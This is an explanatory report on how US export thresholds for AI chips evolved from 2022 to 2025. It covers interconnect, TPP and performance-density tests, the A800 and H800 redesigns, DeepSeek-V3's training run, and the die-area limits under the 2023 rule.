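# How US export limits on AI chips changed from 2022 to 2025: arithmetic, interconnect, density and memory

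## What do chip export thresholds measure?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license for exports of the most capable AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, identifies those chips by comparing their specifications with published thresholds. It has changed which specifications it uses several times. The 2022 test combined a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and added performance density, which is arithmetic speed relative to silicon area. In December 2024 it set a limit on separately sold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. In April 2025 memory bandwidth became a ground for restricting whole chips, starting with the H20, which the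 American chip designer Nvidia was selling in China.

The stated aim of the controls is largely military. In the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that it wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, intelligence analysis and surveillance. Thea Kendler, then the official in charge of export administration at BIS, used AI as the main example of the threat. But when asked what definition of AI the agency had used, Kendler (2022), in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, answered that the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters and are not tied to any definition of AI. If those parameters leave out something that matters for AI work, a manufacturer can sell a chip that is strong in that respect.

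### Arithmetic, memory and links

An AI accelerator is a processor built for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are familiar examples. Each combines arithmetic units, attached memory and links to other chips.

A chip's arithmetic units multiply and add numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, according to JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook that Jacob Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind in 2025. The numbers to be multiplied, chiefly the model's weights, are stored in the attached memory and must first move to the arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which they move, about 3.35 terabytes per second on an H100. The largest models do not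 fit on one chip, so they also depend on the links between chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats fast links as a basic design constraint because many chips must hold one model between them and keep exchanging results. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate of that exchange.

Any of the three can be the bottleneck. The time for arithmetic is the number of operations divided by the arithmetic speed, and the time for moving data is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth of the path they take. A well-written program does both at once, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two, and speeding up the faster one gains almost nothing.

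Hardware has become more likely to be limited by memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing.

Memory capacity, which is separate from memory speed, determines the smallest number of chips that can hold a given model. None of the tests that BIS published from 2022 to 2025 measures capacity.

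### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether a job runs short of arithmetic or of bandwidth depends on how much work it gets out of each byte. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity: the number of operations a job performs divided by the number of bytes it moves. It leads to a simple formula for the best speed a chip can reach, which OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives in this form:

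attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises steadily until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then goes flat. Training material from Argonne National Laboratory (2025) calls the corner the "machine balance". It equals peak arithmetic speed divided by peak memory bandwidth, or about 295 operations per byte for an H100. Extra memory bandwidth helps only jobs below that figure, which leave arithmetic units idle.

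For a language model, the intensity is easy to estimate. A layer whose weights form a matrix of D rows and F columns needs about 2BDF operations to process B tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At two bytes per number, the chip has to move 2DF bytes of weights, 2BD bytes of input and 2BF bytes of output. Dividing operations by bytes gives an intensity of BDF / (BD + DF + BF). In a large model, D and F run to many thousands, so when B is much smaller, DF is by far the largest term in the denominator and the intensity is roughly B, the number of tokens the chip processes at once. The intensity grows with B because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it once per token.

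When an H100 processes one token at a time, memory limits it to 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its peak. With 64 tokens at once, the limit rises to 214 trillion, or 22 percent of peak. The arithmetic units become the limit at around 300 tokens.

Suppose a designer cuts the H100's arithmetic speed to a quarter, about 247 trillion operations per second, and leaves the memory unchanged. A job that processes 64 tokens at a time runs as fast as before, because memory bandwidth already limited it to 214 trillion. A job that processes several thousand tokens at a time runs at a quarter of its former speed. If the designer instead halved the memory bandwidth, the 64-token job would take twice as long and the larger job would slow down very little. Limits on arithmetic and on memory bandwidth therefore restrict different uses of the same chip.

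These are upper limits that real programs don't reach. According to JAX, an H100 usually achieves 80 to 85 percent of its advertised arithmetic peak. The 2022 BIS rule nonetheless uses the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This makes the test easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much of that speed a customer can use.

### Training, prefill and decode

Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed because it processes many tokens at once. In one example from JAX, 128 GPUs share a batch of 512 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. That is around 16,000 tokens per chip, more than fifty times the number needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

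Running a trained model has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip can process the prompt's tokens together because the whole prompt is available from the start. Ma and Patterson compare this stage to training and describe it as often limited by arithmetic. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. At every step the chip has to fetch the weights again to produce just one new token per conversation, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

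An operator can partly offset this by serving many conversations together, which raises the batch size B. The gain is limited because during decode the chip also reads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, and each conversation has its own. JAX analyzes the general case, in which every item in the batch has a separate matrix, and finds that at 8 bits the arithmetic intensity stays near 2 however large the batch grows.

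Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, but there are known exceptions. In the *SPAD* (2025) simulations, prefill became more sensitive to memory bandwidth when the prompt was very short, around 64 tokens, or very long. Decode depends more on arithmetic when batches are large. The same chip may therefore be short of arithmetic for one customer and short of bandwidth for another, which no fixed number on a specification sheet can capture. The balance of demand also shifts over time. Ma and Patterson point to reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer, and these extra tokens all come from decode.

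Interconnect matters when the work is spread over several chips. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* gives an example in which two chips each do half of a matrix multiplication, then swap partial sums over a link that carries 45 gigabytes per second in each direction. At 197 trillion operations per second per chip, the swap takes longer than the arithmetic unless the dimension along which the matrices are split exceeds about 8,750. Halving the link's speed doubles that figure. Large training runs face the same problem across thousands of chips, and past some point adding more chips stops helping, a condition the guide calls "communication bound". But the example also suggests that, at least for large models, dividing the work so that each transfer accompanies more arithmetic can compensate for a slow link.

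When decode runs on several chips, they exchange small, frequent messages over the links between them. Ma and Patterson therefore argue that delay matters more than bandwidth for these links, but BIS has measured links only by bandwidth.

### How a control entry and a license work

BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods called the Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022, and computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Each entry describes the goods it covers, with technical thresholds where they apply, and lists the destinations for which an exporter needs a license. The main destination listed for 3A090 in 2022 was China. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends the license requirement to many chips made abroad with American technology.

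A chip that meets the description can still be exported legally if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a license, and BIS judges each application under a published review policy. In 2022 it adopted a presumption of denial for most chip applications, which means it denies a license unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Case-by-case review has no such default. The review policy can matter as much as the threshold. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China, subject to a list of conditions, but the H200 still needed a license.

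License exceptions are standing permissions that replace an ordinary license for particular goods. In 2023 BIS added one called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), and in December 2024 one for certain shipments of HBM. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, shows how far the outcome under the 2023 rule depends on the buyer as well as the chip:

- An H100 for a customer in China needs a license, and BIS will probably refuse.
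- An H100 for a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia needs one too, and BIS will probably agree.
- An RTX 4090, a gaming chip, qualifies for NAC. A seller shipping it to China must apply to BIS at least 25 days ahead.
- The same gaming chip can go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam with no license.

BIS can also restrict products without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is-informed letter" saying that they now need a license. Weeks before the October 2022 rule, Nvidia and its American rival AMD announced new license requirements for four of their chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Computer makers who used those chips had received no letters and wanted to know how the requirements affected them. Kendler would not confirm that any letters existed and told them that the new rule now applied. A letter is faster than a published rule, but other companies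 may have to guess what is restricted from the recipient's securities filing.

### Tests joined by "and" and tests joined by "or"

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a score of at least 4,800 on an arithmetic measure, bits × TOPS, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. A hypothetical chip that scored 10,000 on arithmetic, more than twice the threshold, but had an interconnect bandwidth of 500 gigabytes per second would fall outside the entry. A manufacturer could therefore stay outside the entry by reducing whichever property its customers would miss least, and leave the other as high as it liked.

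The same rule also contained an "or" test. A lower-level entry, 3A991.p, covered any chip with 8 trillion operations per second *or* 150 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth. The imaginary chip meets both conditions, so its maker would have to go below both thresholds to avoid the entry, which would leave very little of its performance.

An "or" test would be too broad to use everywhere because it covers every product that is strong in even one respect, including many that nobody wants to restrict. BIS could use one in 3A991.p because that entry by itself requires a license for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

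Under the October 2023 rule, whose text is on GovInfo, a chip meets paragraph 3A090.a if its total processing performance (TPP), a more tightly defined successor to bits × TOPS, is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more *and* its performance density is 5.92 or more. Slowing a chip's links no longer keeps it out of the paragraph. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more can avoid the paragraph only by reducing its TPP, but below 4,800 designers can also reduce performance density. CSET thinks officials wanted a lower arithmetic threshold to stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but that 1,600 on its own would have covered gaming cards and discontinued datacenter chips, a range that the density condition narrowed.

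Under the January 2026 policy, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 *and* its total DRAM bandwidth, the combined rate at which data moves between the processor and its attached memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip that reaches either limit loses the easier review, so "and" in a rule that grants something is as strict as "or" in a list of restricted goods.

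### The tests from October 2022 to December 2025

The December 2024 limit on HBM (Federal Register, 2024) uses only one measure, memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a memory package or stack divided by its area.

The US government changed its controls twice in 2025 without publishing numerical limits. In April, it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth "or combination thereof", according to an Nvidia securities filing. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also reached AMD's MI308. On December 8, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The numerical limits for that policy followed in January 2026.

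| Date | Parameter | Number |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 (3A090.a) | Interconnect bandwidth **and** bits × TOPS | 600 GB/s or more **and** 4,800 or more |
| October 2023 (3A090.a) | TPP | 4,800 or more |
| | **or** TPP **and** performance density | 1,600 or more **and** 5.92 or more |
| October 2023 (3A090.b) | TPP **and** performance density | 2,400 to below 4,800 **and** 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| | **or** TPP **and** performance density | 1,600 or more **and** 3.2 to below 5.92 |
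| December 2024 (3A090.c) | Memory bandwidth density of HBM | Above 2 GB/s per mm² |
| April 2025 (notice to Nvidia) | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination | The H20's level; no figure published |
| December 2025 (announcement) | Named chips: H200 and MI325X | None |

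## What did the 2022 rule restrict, and how did the A800 and H800 pass it?

### The August 2022 letters

On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the October rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its best chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100, to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing, which Mejia (2022) reprinted in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The requirement also covered systems built around the two chips, such as Nvidia's DGX servers, and the technology to develop or support them. The government said it was worried that the chips might reach the Chinese or Russian military. According to Fortune (2022), Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

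AMD received similar instructions. It now needed a license to ship its MI250 to China but believed its MI100 was unaffected, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022). BIS sends such letters under section 744.21 of the export regulations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). BIS can invoke that section when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use in China, Russia or a handful of other countries, though the firm added that it rarely does.

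Nvidia's notice already outlined the October test. Besides the named chips, it covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer rate were both at least "roughly equivalent to the A100". Nvidia therefore knew from late August that a future chip would not need a license if either figure was below that level.

### The two conditions in 3A090.a

BIS released the rule on October 7, and the entry for chips took effect on October 21. The entry set two conditions, interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a bits × TOPS product of at least 4,800, and both depend on exact definitions.

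The rule's term for the first quantity is "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", which adds up traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections to other chips. A link that carries 300 gigabytes per second each way therefore counts as 600. The limit applies to chips that "have or are programmable to have" that rate, so a manufacturer could not ship a fast chip with its links slowed in software if the customer could restore their speed.

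The arithmetic measure had no short name until the October 2023 rule introduced the term TPP. It includes bit length because a chip can often process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a count of operations alone would give a different result for each format. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

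Besides conventional processors, the measure covers analog circuits, whose speed the rule multiplies by 8, and circuits built specially for neural networks. If a chip combines several kinds, the rule adds their scores. A designer therefore could not avoid the entry by moving the arithmetic into an unusual type of circuit.

### The technical notes

Notes under the entry specify which numbers count. If a chip works in several formats, its highest score counts. The manufacturer's highest claimed speed is taken as the chip's theoretical maximum speed when all its processing elements run at once.

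Only "dense" operations count toward a chip's score. Many neural networks contain weights that a programmer can set to zero with little harm, and Nvidia's recent chips can skip some of the zeros. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" speed for this case, twice the dense speed. Using the sparse figures would have doubled the score of every chip with this feature, so a chip with only 150 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits would have reached 4,800.

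One loosely drafted note sets the bit length of an operation at the highest bit length of any input *or output*. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products at 32 bits, so a literal reading would count the operation at 32 bits and double the score. The example of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits suggests that BIS didn't intend this. The A100 is above the threshold on either reading, but a chip with 200 trillion such operations per second would score 3,200 if they count as 16-bit and 6,400 if they count as 32-bit.

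The most important exclusion is in the interconnect condition, which doesn't count traffic to and from "volatile memories", including HBM. An A100's memory moves up to 2,039 gigabytes per second, so if memory traffic had counted, the chip would have passed 600 several times over even with no links to other processors. The condition would then no longer have distinguished chips built for clusters. No other part of 3A090.a measured memory either, so a chip's memory bandwidth had no effect on whether it was restricted. This mattered little in 2022 but a great deal later.

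Chips that stayed out of 3A090 usually fell under 3A991.p, the lower entry with the "or" test, which did not restrict ordinary sales to China. The arithmetic limit in 3A991.p does not depend on bit length and is very low for AI chips.

### Working through the A100

Nvidia's A100 data sheet gives the chip's dense speed in each format. Multiplying by the bit length produces the following scores:

| Format | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | Bits × TOPS |
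|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point (tensor cores) | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| TF32, counted as 32 bits | 156 | 32 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |

The highest score is 4,992, which is 4 percent above the threshold. The same sheet lists 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, which is exactly at the threshold. The rule adds up all inputs and outputs, so the chip's ordinary PCIe connection to the rest of the computer, at 64 gigabytes per second, brings the total to 664. The A100 meets both conditions by a small margin.

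This is unlikely to be a coincidence, given the wording of Nvidia's August notice. BIS seems to have set the threshold just below the leading chip on the market. Kendler told exporters that the measures applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today". She also quoted national security advisor Jake Sullivan's new aim for such technologies, which was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" rather than a fixed relative advantage. A threshold that doesn't change serves that aim in principle, because buyers in China stay at the 2022 level while chips elsewhere improve.

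### The A800 and the H800

Within weeks, Reuters found Chinese server makers advertising products with the first redesigned chip, a GPU called the A800. Nvidia confirmed that the A800 was an alternative to the A100 for customers in China (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). The company said that the chip "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and that no one could program it to exceed the limit. This answer closely follows the wording of 3A090.a. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

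Nvidia also said that production of the A800 had started in the third quarter. If it meant the calendar quarter, production began before BIS published the rule. If it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended in October, production began at most about two months after the August notice. Either way, there was too little time to design a new chip, and Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight called the A800 a repackaged A100.

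The specifications support him. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for server buyers, states that the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed, which is 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Both chips perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and have the same memory bandwidth, up to 2,039 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 also gives 400 gigabytes per second for NVLink. Including PCIe, the A800's total transfer rate is 464 gigabytes per second, well below the rule's threshold of 600. Its arithmetic score of 4,992 is still above the rule's arithmetic threshold.

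Nvidia then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. By May 2023, it had told investors in a quarterly filing that it had sold the A800 and H800 in China as products outside the license requirements, and warned that the government might restrict them next (NVIDIA (2023)). The best public description of the H800 is in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2025)), written by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, an Nvidia customer. The paper reports that Nvidia reduced NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. Nvidia also gives 900 gigabytes per second for the H100 generation.

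| Chip | 16-bit dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits × TOPS | NVLink (GB/s) | NVLink GB/s per trillion operations per second | Meets 3A090.a (2022)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 1.92 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 1.28 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 0.91 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 0.40 | No |

Within about half a year, the rule had failed to keep buyers in China at the 2022 level. They could legally buy the H800, which scores more than three times the threshold and has triple the A100's arithmetic speed. 3A090.a also set no limit on the arithmetic speed of later chips, as long as their links stayed below 600 GB/s.

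The fifth column shows that the A800 has more link bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic than the H100, the most advanced chip Nvidia then sold. Customers outside China were building the largest clusters in the world out of H100s. If the H100's ratio of 0.91 was enough for those clusters, the A800's 1.28 was enough too, though it left somewhat less spare bandwidth than the A100 had. The H800's ratio was cut much further, to 0.40.

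Zhao and colleagues mention that Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. This made no difference under 3A090.a, because the chip's 16-bit and 8-bit scores are far higher. The reduction is consistent with a different part of the October rule, which restricted supplies for supercomputers in China. Kendler described that part as applying to machines with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits within a specified physical volume. About 5,100 A800s in that space would reach the limit. Training a neural network doesn't require 64-bit arithmetic the way scientific simulation does, so the reduction didn't affect AI customers.

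### What slower links cost

Lam told Reuters that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a data center that used thousands of chips together. Lenovo, which sells servers, advertised that the chip could "efficiently scale up to thousands of GPUs". How much performance is lost depends on how programmers divide the work, and a rough calculation shows the range.

Tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each hold a slice of every weight matrix, is the method that relies most on NVLink. For example, eight GPUs in one server might share a feed-forward block, a standard part of a language model made up of a D × 4D matrix and a 4D × D matrix. For B tokens, the block needs 16BD² operations, or 2BD² per GPU. Each GPU then has only a partial result, and all eight must add theirs together. With the usual ring method and two bytes per number, each GPU sends about 3.5BD bytes.

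An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second in one direction and an H800 can send 200. Dividing the bytes by the link speed, and the operations by the peak arithmetic speed, gives this comparison:

time for transfer ÷ time for arithmetic ≈ 3,850 / D on an H100, and 8,650 / D on an H800

For a large model with D = 8,192, the transfer takes a little under half as long as the arithmetic on an H100, and slightly longer than the arithmetic on an H800. If the program cannot do both at once, the H800 needs about 40 percent more time than the H100 for the same block. For the older pair, the ratio of transfer time to arithmetic time is 1,820 / D on an A100 and 2,730 / D on an A800, so under the same conditions the A800 needs only 9 percent more time than the A100.

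These figures assume that the arithmetic runs at peak speed. Real programs run it more slowly, so transfers take up a smaller share of the total time. Programmers can also overlap part of the transfer with other work, or avoid tensor parallelism. A job that fits on one GPU never uses the links, so it runs as fast on an A800 as on an A100.

### DeepSeek's training run

The best evidence about a large job on H800s comes from DeepSeek, which used them to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. NVLink connected the chips within a server, and InfiniBand, a fast network, connected the servers. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours,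 which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to leading closed models.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks, called "experts", and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But the experts are on different GPUs, many of them in different servers, so the GPUs must constantly send token data to one another. DeepSeek found that the traffic between servers took about as long as the computation. Without changes, this traffic would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

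The engineers attacked this from several directions:

- They limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs inside.
- They wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches into the model from both ends and computes on one batch while another is in transit.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each GPU to manage communication, about 15 percent of the chip, and tuned that code with low-level instructions.
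- They sent part of the data at 8 bits per number instead of 16.
- They saved enough memory elsewhere to train without tensor parallelism.

Only the last item on this list clearly traces back to Nvidia's redesign, although a good deal of commentary read the whole list as ways around the export rule. The bottleneck in the first two items is InfiniBand, which carries about 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, against roughly 160 that DeepSeek could get out of NVLink in practice. The 2022 rule did not slow InfiniBand. A server full of H100s typically has the same 400-gigabit network adapters, one per GPU, so a company training V3 on H100s would have faced the same bottleneck between servers. For the last item, Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth, as the calculation above would predict.

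Zhao and colleagues report that each of DeepSeek's GPUs sustained about 385 trillion useful operations per second during training, or 39 percent of its peak at 16 bits. These figures imply a peak of 989 trillion, which confirms that the H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed. Neither paper includes the same run on H100s, so there is no direct measurement of how much the slower links reduced performance. Suppose, generously, that faster links would have raised utilization from 39 to 50 percent. The run would then have taken 42 days instead of 54. DeepSeek could have made up the difference by adding about 580 H800s to its 2,048. That would have been a real expense but far from a barrier, particularly since no license requirement limited how many H800s a Chinese company could buy.

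The run is much weaker evidence for another claim people often draw from it, that DeepSeek trained a leading model for under $6 million in spite of the controls. The low cost came mainly from the model's design. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which an H800 handles at twice its 16-bit speed. Those savings show DeepSeek's skill, but they would have been available on any chip of that generation, and spreading experts across GPUs made the communication problem worse. The 39 percent figure is the relevant evidence on the interconnect limit.

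That number also depends on skill. A less able team might have reached 25 percent on the same machines, and the limit would have hindered it more. One successful run shows that the limit could be overcome, but not how many companies could have done it. Skill has probably become less of an advantage since, because DeepSeek published its methods and released its communication code in 2025.

### For and against an interconnect threshold

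The original argument for the test was that it was narrow. Kendler said that BIS had designed its measures to affect ordinary commerce as little as possible. Gregory Allen (2022) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* that a high interconnect speed marks a chip meant for the data centers that train and run large AI models. A chip without it will probably work alone or in a small group.

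Nvidia could still sell its RTX 4090 gaming card in China under the 2022 rule, which restricted only chips that also had a fast interconnect. The card has enough arithmetic speed to reach the 4,800 threshold, as its treatment under the 2023 rule makes clear, but it has no NVLink and connects to the rest of the computer over PCIe. A threshold of 4,800 on arithmetic alone would have caught it along with the A100, though BIS was not trying to restrict gaming cards.

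Interconnect bandwidth was a good way to identify chips made for clusters until chip designers responded to the rule. Nvidia could reduce the link speed of an existing chip within weeks and leave everything else unchanged. After that, the test no longer separated data-center chips from the rest. The A800 and H800 were data-center chips in every respect, and makers of data-center servers sold them for that purpose, but the rule treated them like a gaming card.

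BIS came to the same view in October 2023. It found that chips just below the limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, and it replaced the interconnect limit with limits on performance density. Lenovo withdrew its A800 products nine days after the announcement. DeepSeek published its V3 results 14 months after BIS's finding, so they did not prompt the change, but they supplied the strongest public evidence that BIS had been right. "Nearly comparable" seems a fair description of the A800, whose penalty was small even in the unfavorable case above. Whether it fits the H800 depends more on what software work the customer was willing to do.

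Part of the rule's failure came from the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second rather than the choice to limit interconnect bandwidth. That was the A100's NVLink speed, so a designer could go below it and still offer links that most customers would find adequate. A limit of 150, the figure in 3A991.p, would have cut the H800's remaining bandwidth by more than half and made tensor parallelism across a server impractical for models of ordinary width. But DeepSeek had already stopped using tensor parallelism, and V3's main bottleneck was a network running at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. To slow a training run like V3's, BIS would have needed a limit low enough to interfere with the chip's ordinary PCIe connection, which runs at about 128 gigabytes per second on the H100 generation. Every modern accelerator has such a connection, so the test would no longer have exempted stand-alone chips,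 which was its purpose.

A lower limit on interconnect bandwidth would also not have affected work that stays on one chip or moves little data between chips. The government still restricted chips by interconnect bandwidth again in its April 2025 notice to Nvidia.

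## How did the 2023 rule use total performance and performance density?

BIS released its revision of 3A090 on October 17, 2023, and the new entry took effect a month later. The revision dropped the condition on interconnect bandwidth and added a threshold for performance density. BIS's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, describes the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

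One passage in the official notice wrongly says that ECCN 3A090 still includes interconnect bandwidth. A commenter had asked for a definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the 2022 term for this measure. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". But neither 3A090.a, 3A090.b nor the technical notes below them mention a transfer rate. The measure remains only in the lower entry, 3A991.p, still at 150 gigabytes per second. The reply is probably left over from an earlier draft. The notice contained at least one other leftover, a reference to a "Note 4" that BIS had cut from the entry before publication.

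### Total processing performance

The 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them. Commenters objected that the industry had no consistent definition, and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The basic step in matrix multiplication is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. An exporter could count each step as one operation or two, so a chip that performs 150 trillion steps per second at 16 bits could score either 2,400 or 4,800.

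Total processing performance (TPP) settles the matter with a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The 2 follows the data-sheet convention of counting each step as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

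The 2023 rule uses the bit length of the largest input to the multiplication, which removes the 2022 note's ambiguity about outputs. BIS kept the other counting conventions, so the A100's score is still 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

### Performance density and the area that counts

The second formula is simpler:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with a "non-planar" transistor process. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries current stands up from the silicon surface, usually as a thin fin, instead of lying flat in it. This gives better control of the current and lets designers pack transistors more tightly. CSET notes that non-planar processes are typically those of 16 nanometers or below, which include the ones used for all of Nvidia's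 recent AI chips.

Because older silicon doesn't count toward the applicable area, a manufacturer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap die from an outdated factory. A chip made entirely on a planar process has an applicable area of zero, so its performance density is undefined. BIS presumably didn't want to restrict such chips by density, but the technical note doesn't cover them.

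According to CSET, Kendler also said at a November 2023 briefing that the area used to calculate performance density includes the whole logic die, even its caches, which are small memories built into the die. It doesn't include separate memory stacks such as HBM. A designer can therefore lower a chip's performance density by enlarging its cache, which may also make the chip more useful, but not by adding HBM.

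Exporters have to calculate both figures at the highest level of integration, up to a circuit board. Several small dies in one package count as one chip, and so do several packages bonded to the same board.

### The two tiers

The new entry has two paragraphs, each with two alternative conditions. A chip meets 3A090.a if it has either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

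It meets 3A090.b if it has either

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Datacenter chips in 3A090.a need a license for China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Those in 3A090.b can use License Exception NAC if BIS doesn't object.

BIS did not explain how it chose 5.92. The A100's 826 mm² die gives it a performance density of 6.04. The 5.92 threshold is about 2 percent below that, and the TPP threshold of 4,800 is 4 percent below the A100's TPP, so BIS seems to have based both thresholds on the A100.

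### How large a die a chip needs to escape

A datacenter chip falls outside 3A090 only if it meets none of the four conditions. Since density is TPP divided by area, the conditions set a minimum die area for each level of TPP. There is no minimum for a TPP below 1,600. From 1,600 to just below 2,400, the density has to be less than 3.2, so the area has to exceed TPP ÷ 3.2. From 2,400 to just below 4,800, the density has to be less than 1.6, so the area has to exceed TPP ÷ 1.6. At 4,800 or above, the chip is covered whatever its area.

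| TPP | In 3A090.a if the area is at most | Free of 3A090 if the area is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 mm² | 500 mm² |
| 2,000 | 338 mm² | 625 mm² |
| Just below 2,400 | 405 mm² | 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | 405 mm² | 1,500 mm² |
| 3,600 | 608 mm² | 2,250 mm² |
| Just below 4,800 | 811 mm² | 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | Any area | Never |

Chips with an area between the two columns fall in 3A090.b.

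The most important change in the table comes at a TPP of 2,400, where the required area doubles from 750 to 1,500 mm². The lithography machines that print circuits have a standard exposure of 26 by 33 millimeters, which limits an ordinary die to 858 mm². A single die can therefore meet the 750 mm² requirement but not the 1,500 mm² one. This makes a TPP of 2,400 the limit for free export of a single-die datacenter chip, half the 4,800 that most descriptions of the rule give first. It corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly less than half the A100's speed.

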